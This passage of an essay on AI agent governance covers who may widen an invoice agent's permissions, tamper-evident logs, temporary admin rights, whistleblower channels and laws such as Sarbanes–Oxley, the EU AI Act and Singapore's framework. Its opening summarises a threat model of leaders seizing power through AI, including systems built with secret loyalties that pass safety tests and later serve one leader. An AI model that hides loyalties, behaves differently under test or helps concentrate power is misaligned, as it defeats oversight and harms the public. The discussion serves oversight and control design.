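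Davidson and colleagues describe three ways this could happen. Leaders could replace staff with AI systems that are openly loyal to them. The head of an AI project could build secret loyalties into a system, so that it passes its safety tests but serves that leader once a government or army has begun to use it. Or a few senior people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them for planning, persuasion and cyberattacks. They recommend rules against such uses, audits for secret loyalties, and access to the strongest systems for several independent parties.

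The first route could occur on a small scale in an ordinary company. If the chief executive told the distributor's clerks to pay a $20,000 invoice from an unknown supplier, they would probably ask questions. An agent would flag the invoice only if its instructions or policy required it to. If the company also replaces the finance director's review with an AI reviewer, and the chief executive can edit the reviewer's instructions, the payment may go through without anyone in a position to object. Automating an approval can therefore remove a check on executives even if the AI reviewer makes fewer mistakes than the person it replaces.

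The larger argument is a forecast that depends on AI being able to do most of what soldiers, officials and engineers do. In the Grok cases, a leader changed a chatbot's answers, which is far less than seizing a government. Courts, shareholders and rival companies with similar technology also constrain leaders. Davidson and colleagues' proposal to spread access would strengthen the constraint from rivals, and their argument is weakest where several competitors already have comparable systems. Asking for safeguards early is still reasonable, because a leader who has already gained control has little reason to accept them.

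Somebody must be able to act quickly when an AI system misbehaves, so shutting down a chatbot that is praising Hitler shouldn't require five signatures. The distributor's approach to emergencies would work here too. One person could stop the system, but several would have to agree to widen its permissions or change whose instructions it follows.

A reader's comment on the essay describes a harder problem. In what the reader calls the cynical world, political leaders who fear such a coup install their allies to supervise AI companies, so that any coup benefits their side. The reader does not endorse this view. Another comment replies that only one small group can win such a contest, so anyone who joins it will probably lose. That gives rivals some reason to prefer shared control, though people who expect to win may not be persuaded. The same problem exists at the distributor, where an oversight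 committee that the chief executive appoints may just give the chief executive more votes.

### Logs that reveal tampering

An administrator who can edit the change log can hide a bad permission change. NIST advises having different people administer access rights and audit logs, which helps, but the log administrator could still alter the logs. A tamper-evident log lets others detect such alterations afterwards.

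The usual method is to give each entry a hash, a short fingerprint that software calculates from the entry and the fingerprint before it:

`fingerprint(n) = hash(entry n, fingerprint(n − 1))`

Suppose the security administrator raises the limit for 15 minutes, long enough for the agent to pay a false invoice:

```
41   18:40   limit 5000 -> 25000    fingerprint a71f
42   18:55   limit 25000 -> 5000    fingerprint 3c08
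43   09:10   supplier added         fingerprint e15b
```

If the administrator deletes entries 41 and 42, the fingerprint of entry 43 no longer matches, because the software calculated it from 3c08. An administrator with full control of the log can hide the deletion by recalculating every later fingerprint. ContextNest's linked checksums have this weakness. The distributor can detect such a rewrite if it sends the newest fingerprint to someone the administrator does not control, such as its outside accountant. If the accountant received e15b at 10:00 and the rewritten log produces a different value for entry 43, somebody has altered the log.

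If the distributor sends a fingerprint only once a day, at noon, the administrator has all morning to erase the previous evening's entries. Sending every fingerprint immediately avoids this delay and takes almost no extra resources.

Even a perfect log has limits. An administrator may switch logging off, so the accountant should also receive an entry at regular intervals and ask questions if one is missing. After an account takeover, the log shows the victim's account but doesn't identify the intruder. It also doesn't show that an executive ordered a change by phone, unless the administrator has to record who requested each change.

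### Administrator rights that expire

Many companies give administrators permanent rights that are used for a few hours a month. Companies can instead require administrators to request those rights for a specific job and remove them automatically after a set time.

Twenty administrators with permanent rights have a combined 20 × 168 = 3,360 hours of powerful access a week. If each needs only two hours a week, temporary rights reduce the total to 40 hours, or about 1.2%. An intruder who steals a password at a random moment will then usually get an ordinary account. The intruder can wait or request the rights, but a colleague may notice a request made at 3 a.m. Temporary rights therefore work best against account takeovers.

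Granting rights temporarily does much less against malicious insiders, who can invent a plausible reason to ask. If software grants every request automatically, the company gets a record of the request, but no second person judges it. A change also outlasts the administrator's right to make it, as role assignments do in ARBAC97, so a raised limit still needs its own end date. Two people should have to agree to any change to the system that grants temporary rights, as with the separation rule.

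### Publishing changes

Publication revealed xAI's February change but not the instructions behind the July failure, because the published text was incomplete. Willison recommends updating the published text automatically, which would also make it harder for an insider to leave something out on purpose.

In July 2025, few AI companies published their prompts. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), released that month, credited Anthropic with publishing prompts for its Claude apps and logging changes to them, but found no such disclosure for OpenAI's or Google DeepMind's leading systems. Even Anthropic's published version left out the descriptions of the model's tools, which are among the parts of an agent's prompt that an outsider would most want to check.

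The distributor should not make its payment limit public, because fraudsters would learn how large a false invoice can be before a person looks at it. It can automatically send every change to the finance department, the accounts-payable clerks and its outside accountant. The clerks are especially useful recipients because they would quickly question a $25,000 limit for a supplier they don't recognize.

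Publication makes it harder for an insider to act secretly, but it doesn't let readers refuse a change. Musk publicly announced that he would change Grok's answer, and xAI changed it. Users could only object or leave. Restraining an executive who doesn't mind publicity requires a stronger check.

### Reporting outside the administrator's control

People who notice something wrong need somewhere safe to report it. In ACFE's data, tips uncovered 43% of the frauds, nearly three times as many as the next most common method. Employees supplied 55% of the tips, customers 21% and vendors 11%. The median fraud lasted 12 months at organizations with a reporting hotline and 17 months at those without. Organizations with hotlines probably have other good controls too, so the hotline may not explain the whole difference.

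Most people now send tips by email or through a website, and the distributor's security administrator may run both. An employee reporting the administrator needs a channel where the administrator cannot read or delete messages, such as an outside reporting service. A report about the chief executive should go to board members whom the chief executive cannot dismiss.

If employees believe that raising concerns with their supervisors could get them fired, an internal channel will receive few reports. Bloomberg Government's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) reports on a lawsuit by Devin Kim, an engineer who alleges that xAI dismissed him in September 2025 before a planned presentation to its leaders about safety. A court would have to decide whether his allegations are true.

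Whether an oversight body is independent depends on who appoints, pays and can dismiss its members. The body also needs to be able to read the logs without asking the administrator, and to suspend a change while it investigates. If it can only report to the chief executive, it can do little about a change the chief executive ordered.

If a chief executive owns the whole company, there may be no internal body that meets these conditions. This matters less for the distributor's payment limit, because an owner who overrides the finance director is mostly risking their own money. When the owner of an AI company changes how a widely used model behaves, much of the risk falls on the model's users, so ownership is a weaker reason to leave that decision to one person.

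## What laws and standards require

Laws can restrict what an owner or chief executive decides alone, but none of the main laws and standards that affect AI agents specifies who must approve a higher payment limit. The Sarbanes–Oxley Act, a US law on company accounts, is the most likely to affect the distributor. Auditors check part of it under *AS 2201*, a standard from the PCAOB, the US board that oversees them. Laws written for AI mostly cover other uses or much larger companies. The most detailed advice on agents, such as the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), is voluntary.

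| Source | Who has to follow it | Who decides an agent's permissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes–Oxley, section 404 | Companies listed in the US | Management, with no post named |
| AS 2201 | Their auditors | Anyone with suitable authority and competence |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Organizations that use high-risk AI, from December 2027 | Not specified |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Developers of the most powerful models | Not specified |
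| NIST's security controls | US federal agencies; optional for others | Whoever the organization designates |
| Singapore's framework | Nobody; it is voluntary | Senior leaders, as an illustration |

### Sarbanes–Oxley and the invoice agent

If the distributor's shares trade on a US exchange, it must comply with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and other large companies. Section 404 requires management to assess every year whether the company's internal control over financial reporting works. Larger listed companies also need an outside auditor's opinion on it. Under section 302, the chief executive and the chief financial officer personally certify that they are responsible for these controls. Both therefore answer for the invoice agent's limit, but they can let somebody else set it.

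The PCAOB's definition of internal control over financial reporting includes reasonable assurance that a company spends money only as its management and directors have authorized. If an engineer raises an agent's spending limit without authority, the company has a control problem even if every invoice the agent pays is genuine.

The *Guide to Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* (2019), from the Center for Audit Quality, which represents US audit firms, includes segregation of duties and IT general controls among its key concepts. IT general controls govern who can get into a company's systems and change its programs. Auditors care about these controls because they can't rely on an automated check if the process for changing it is unreliable.

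Consider how the auditor would treat the move to $25,000. If the agent again receives ten invoices a day between the old limit and the new one, worth $10,000 on average, the amount that loses human review is

`10 invoices × $10,000 × 250 working days = $25 million a year`

The auditor first assesses whether the remaining controls, as designed, would catch a serious error if people with the necessary authority and competence operated them. Sign-off by a finance director who doesn't understand the proposals could fail this test. The auditor then checks how the controls work in practice, perhaps by picking several policy changes from the log, asking for the approval behind each one, and comparing the approved limit with the live one. A list of accounts that can load a new policy would also be useful. If the engineer's account is on it and nothing else prevents an unapproved change, the auditor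 can report a deficiency even though the engineer has never misused the access.

The most serious kind of deficiency is a material weakness, which means there is a reasonable possibility that the controls will miss a material error in the accounts. Auditors judge this by the errors that could occur, whether or not any have. An unguarded limit on $25 million of payments might well qualify, but one on an agent that buys $3,000 of stationery a year would not. Another control, such as a careful monthly comparison of payments with suppliers' statements, can make up for the gap. If the weakness remains at year-end, management has to disclose it and cannot report that its controls are effective.

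The law lets the company choose who approves changes, so management could try to comply by authorizing the engineer, in writing, to set any limit alone. The engineer's changes would then be authorized, but the auditor would still have to consider whether one person could cause a material error that nobody else would notice, which makes some choices of approver hard to defend.

AS 2201 also gives companies a practical reason to put limits in software. An auditor who has tested a fully automated control can rely on that test in later years if the control has not changed and the company has good controls over access and program changes. The auditor could do this for the payment service's comparison of each amount with $25,000, but not for the agent's judgment that an invoice matches a purchase order, because the model may decide differently after an update or even when given the same invoice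 twice. Moving a limit from the prompt into the payment service may therefore lower a company's audit costs as well as make the limit firmer.

The standard also covers executives. Auditors must consider controls against management override, and they treat any fraud by senior management, however small, as a sign of material weakness. Amendments that take effect on December 15, 2026 concern audit firms' own quality control and do not change this approach.

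However, Sarbanes–Oxley's internal-control duties are meant only to keep a company's financial reporting accurate, and an agent with permission to email customer records to outsiders could do great harm without causing an error in the accounts. These duties also don't apply to an ordinary private company, so if the distributor's shares are not publicly traded, it can let the engineer set the limit without breaking this law.

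### Laws written for AI

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires an organization that uses a high-risk AI system to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Article 14 describes what these people need to be able to do, which includes disregarding or reversing the system's output and stopping it. Someone could have this authority and all these powers without any say in what the system is permitted to do. If an overseer stops an agent, Article 26 doesn't settle whether an engineer may give it wider permissions the next day. It also leaves organizations free to arrange their own staff and resources for oversight.

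The Act lists screening job applicants as a high-risk use, but not paying suppliers. The distributor would therefore have to appoint overseers if it used an agent to choose warehouse staff in Rotterdam. This duty was due to start on August 2, 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed it to December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules.

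Under Article 25, a company that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the duties of its provider, the company that put it on the market. If the distributor gave its hiring agent a power that the vendor had never assessed, such as rejecting applicants without human review, the distributor might take on the vendor's legal duties. That is a good reason to involve a lawyer in the decision, though the Act doesn't require it.

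California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to companies that develop the most powerful AI models. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must cover the company's internal governance, the risks of using its own models internally, and the protection of unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from unauthorized changes by insiders or outsiders. If the company makes a material change to the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and explain why. SB 53 addresses some internal changes, but the company still chooses who may change an agent's permissions. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also requires published frameworks and leaves that choice to the company, so neither law would have settled who at xAI could edit Grok's prompt.

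### NIST's unfinished guidance

NIST's existing controls on separation of duties (AC-5) and changes (CM-3 to CM-5) apply to agents as they do to other software, but each organization has to work out how. For example, a company has to decide for itself whether CM-5 should cover its approved supplier list. NIST plans to help with overlays, which are selections of controls adapted to a particular kind of system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists one overlay for single agents and another for multi-agent systems. The title follows a September 2026 executive order that tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". In October 2026, both agent overlays were still proposals, and the only draft NIST offered was an outline for predictive AI.

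NIST's work on agent identity is also at an early stage. The February 2026 concept paper by Booth and colleagues consists mostly of questions. One is "How do we handle delegation of authority for 'on behalf of' scenarios?" Another is whether authorization policies can change automatically when an agent's situation changes. These questions concern how software should identify an agent and check its rights. The paper includes no question about who in an organization should approve wider rights.

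The omission matters most for automatic changes. One standard the paper considers, Next Generation Access Control, supports policy updates triggered by events. The distributor could use such a rule to raise the agent's limit to $25,000 whenever two clerks are absent. Whoever wrote the rule would hold authority over the limit, and whoever records absences would hold some too, though less. The finance director would need to approve the rule, because no one would approve each increase.

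*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses. The NCCoE, the NIST center that runs this work, has published a summary of the comments and invites feedback on a rolling basis, according to its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. The center plans to demonstrate existing identity standards on working systems, so its guidance will probably cover credentials in more detail than who approves a change.

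NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post that draws on the comments, describes mistakes organizations are making. People share their own passwords with agents, leave long-lived keys in configuration files, and grant much broader access than a task needs. Like Ibrahim and Li, NIST recommends giving each agent its own identity. NIST would also bind that identity to the user or system that operates the agent.

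The post is more cautious about human approval. Agents often find in the middle of a task that they need another tool or data source, and the obvious solution is to ask the user. NIST warns of the same fatigue that Anthropic found among its testers, but the user may also lack the authority to approve the request. An accounts clerk can tell whether the agent needs the payroll database to finish its task, but usually has no right to grant it access. NIST mentions plans that a user approves before the agent starts, and acknowledges that "standards may not exist to govern this challenge".

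Respondents to a different NIST request, about agent security in general, made similar demands. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement that established security principles still apply but need adapting to agents. Respondents wanted the government to offer implementation guidance and promote standards.

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which supervises US brokerage firms, warned in its 2026 oversight report that agents may act beyond the authority a user intended. It suggested that firms consider where people should oversee agents and how to restrict them, but left each firm to decide who sets the restrictions.

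### Singapore's framework

Singapore's framework goes further than NIST's documents in assigning decisions to people. It is voluntary, although organizations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, as Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* points out. IMDA divides responsibility among four groups:

| Group | Main responsibilities | At the distributor |
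|---|---|---|
| Key decision makers | Permitted uses, including limits on data access; escalation processes | Chief executive and finance director |
| Product teams | Design, testing and monitoring | Engineer |
| Cybersecurity teams | Basic safeguards and attack testing | Security administrator |
| Users | Responsible use and reporting of problems | Accounts-payable staff |

This supports giving the finance director the final say on the limit. But IMDA presents the division only as an illustration, and its key decision makers include department leaders as well as executives. The accounts-payable manager leads a department, so he or she could also claim to be a key decision maker.

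IMDA advises organizations to prevent people from giving an agent greater permissions than they have themselves, and to record each delegation. If the manager may approve invoices only up to $10,000, this rule would prevent the manager from giving the agent a $25,000 limit. The engineer could not set that limit either, because the engineer has no authority to spend the company's money.

IMDA's rule works less well for someone who already has the authority. Under it, a manager who may approve invoices up to $25,000 could give the agent the same limit, even though approving an invoice and raising the agent's limit are different powers.

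IMDA also recommends that organizations define which changes trigger a review and match the depth of the review to the risk. Small changes to a prompt may get a light review, while "material changes such as model updates or autonomy adjustments" may need a full one. A higher payment limit gives the agent more autonomy in IMDA's sense, because fewer payments need a person's approval. IMDA doesn't specify who should carry out the full review. A light review of prompt changes can also be risky, because a one-line edit can cause losses through payments below the limit.

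On ownership, IMDA would tie each agent's identity to "a supervising agent, a human user, or an organisational department". The first option would allow one program to be responsible for another. Microsoft is stricter and requires a human sponsor. The distributor would do better to follow Microsoft's rule for an agent that spends money.

#### Two companies' arrangements

The framework includes case studies from companies. In one, Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director issues a credential that sets which employee records the agent may use, the rules for expense claims, and a ceiling on the total bank transfer, equal to the base salary bill plus a margin. Secure hardware checks every action against the credential and blocks any that it doesn't allow.

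This arrangement has a named approver, firm enforcement and a permission that lasts for one payroll cycle. It also caps the total, unlike the distributor's limit per invoice. But the case study mentions no second approver, so a dishonest or careless director might set the margin too high. The distributor could copy the monthly ceiling and have someone outside the payments department confirm it.

Dayos, a company that automates business software, uses an agent to handle its internal IT requests. The company scored each type of request by how much harm an error would do, whether someone could reverse it, and whether a person could realistically review it.

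| Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, access requests | Act once the user confirms; a reviewer audits a selection every two weeks |
| 30% | Corrections to accounting categories | Propose a fix that an engineer must approve |
| 10% | Security changes, permission modifications | Nothing |

Dayos keeps the agent away from permission changes, as Lee and Lee would. But it puts access requests in the automated group, and granting one can also give somebody a new permission. Dayos may have meant only routine requests, such as access to a shared calendar. If the distributor used the same categories, it would have to prevent anyone from getting into the supplier list through an ordinary access request.

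### Agents that work across organizations

The laws and guidance mostly assume that one organization controls the agent and its surroundings. NIST's concept paper excludes external agents from untrusted sources, at least for now. NIST says its planned multi-agent overlay will cover agents that work together with limited human supervision, which could mean agents at one company or at several.

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, distinguish three situations by how much common governance the agents share. For the distributor, they might look like this:

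| Situation | Example | Who can change the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | The invoice agent works with the distributor's own purchasing agent | The distributor |
| Federated governance | The invoice agent deals with suppliers' agents on a shared trading platform | Each company for its own agent; the members or operator for the platform |
| Open environment | The invoice agent deals with an unknown seller's agent on the internet | No one for the whole system |

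Suppose the distributor joins such a platform. The finance director approved the $25,000 limit partly because a clerk phones suppliers to confirm new bank details. The platform's operator then decides to accept new details from suppliers' agents and pass them straight to customers. An intruder takes over one of those agents and enters a different account, and the distributor's agent sends $18,000 to it. The operator was entitled to change its rules and each agent stayed within its permissions, but nobody at the distributor had agreed to drop the phone call.

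The distributor could have its own payment service hold any payment to a changed account until a clerk has phoned the supplier. This safeguard would remain in place whatever the platform did. The distributor could also ask the operator for advance notice of rule changes and put them through its own change control. With an unknown seller on the open internet, it would have only the first option, because there is no operator to ask.

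It is harder to find out who controls the other company's agent. SpruceID, which sells digital identity software, asked NIST to support a chain of delegation that leads back to a responsible legal person. A company counts as a legal person, so the chain could show which supplier an agent represents without showing who at that supplier can widen the agent's powers. In a comment on NIST's blog post, a reader from Hushmesh, which sells an alternative, argues that partners also depend on the administrators, keys and policy systems behind each agent. The point is sound despite Hushmesh's commercial interest. The distributor can divide its own duties carefully and still lose money because one administrator at a supplier can change everything there.

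Reid and colleagues show where a company's own controls stop working and try to identify who else could act. They make no policy recommendations, and they exclude failures in which a person breaks the rules the organizations have agreed on, such as those caused by an insider at a partner company.

### Permissions that a vendor sets

A similar problem arises when the distributor rents its invoice agent. The vendor might raise the default limit for all customers from $5,000 to $10,000, or add a tool that updates suppliers' bank details. It could fully separate the duties of writing, approving and activating the change among its own staff without giving anyone at the distributor a say.

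If the distributor is listed, its management remains responsible for its internal controls under Sarbanes–Oxley. Companies usually rely on a report from the vendor's auditor on whether the vendor follows its own procedures, including those for software changes. This report helps rule out a change made by a careless or dishonest vendor employee, but it doesn't show that the distributor's finance director wanted the new limit. These reports also list controls that customers must operate themselves, and checking the limit after each update could easily be one that nobody at the distributor has taken on.

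IMDA recommends that contracts with vendors state who is responsible for what, particularly for security, performance and data protection. It recommends asking for a separate identity for each agent, narrowly scoped keys, and logs of the agent's tool calls. The contract should also name the person at the distributor who must consent to any wider permission, and give the distributor access to the record of permission changes.

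A small customer may not have enough bargaining power to get those terms. When a vendor lacks the right controls, IMDA advises customers to look for an alternative or give the agent less to do. The drug company MSD, another of the framework's case studies, restricts agents inside its vendors' software to that software by default. The distributor could let the rented agent prepare payments but keep the bank credentials in its own payment service. Even if the vendor then raised its default limit to $10,000, the distributor's service would still hold every payment above $5,000 for a person to approve.
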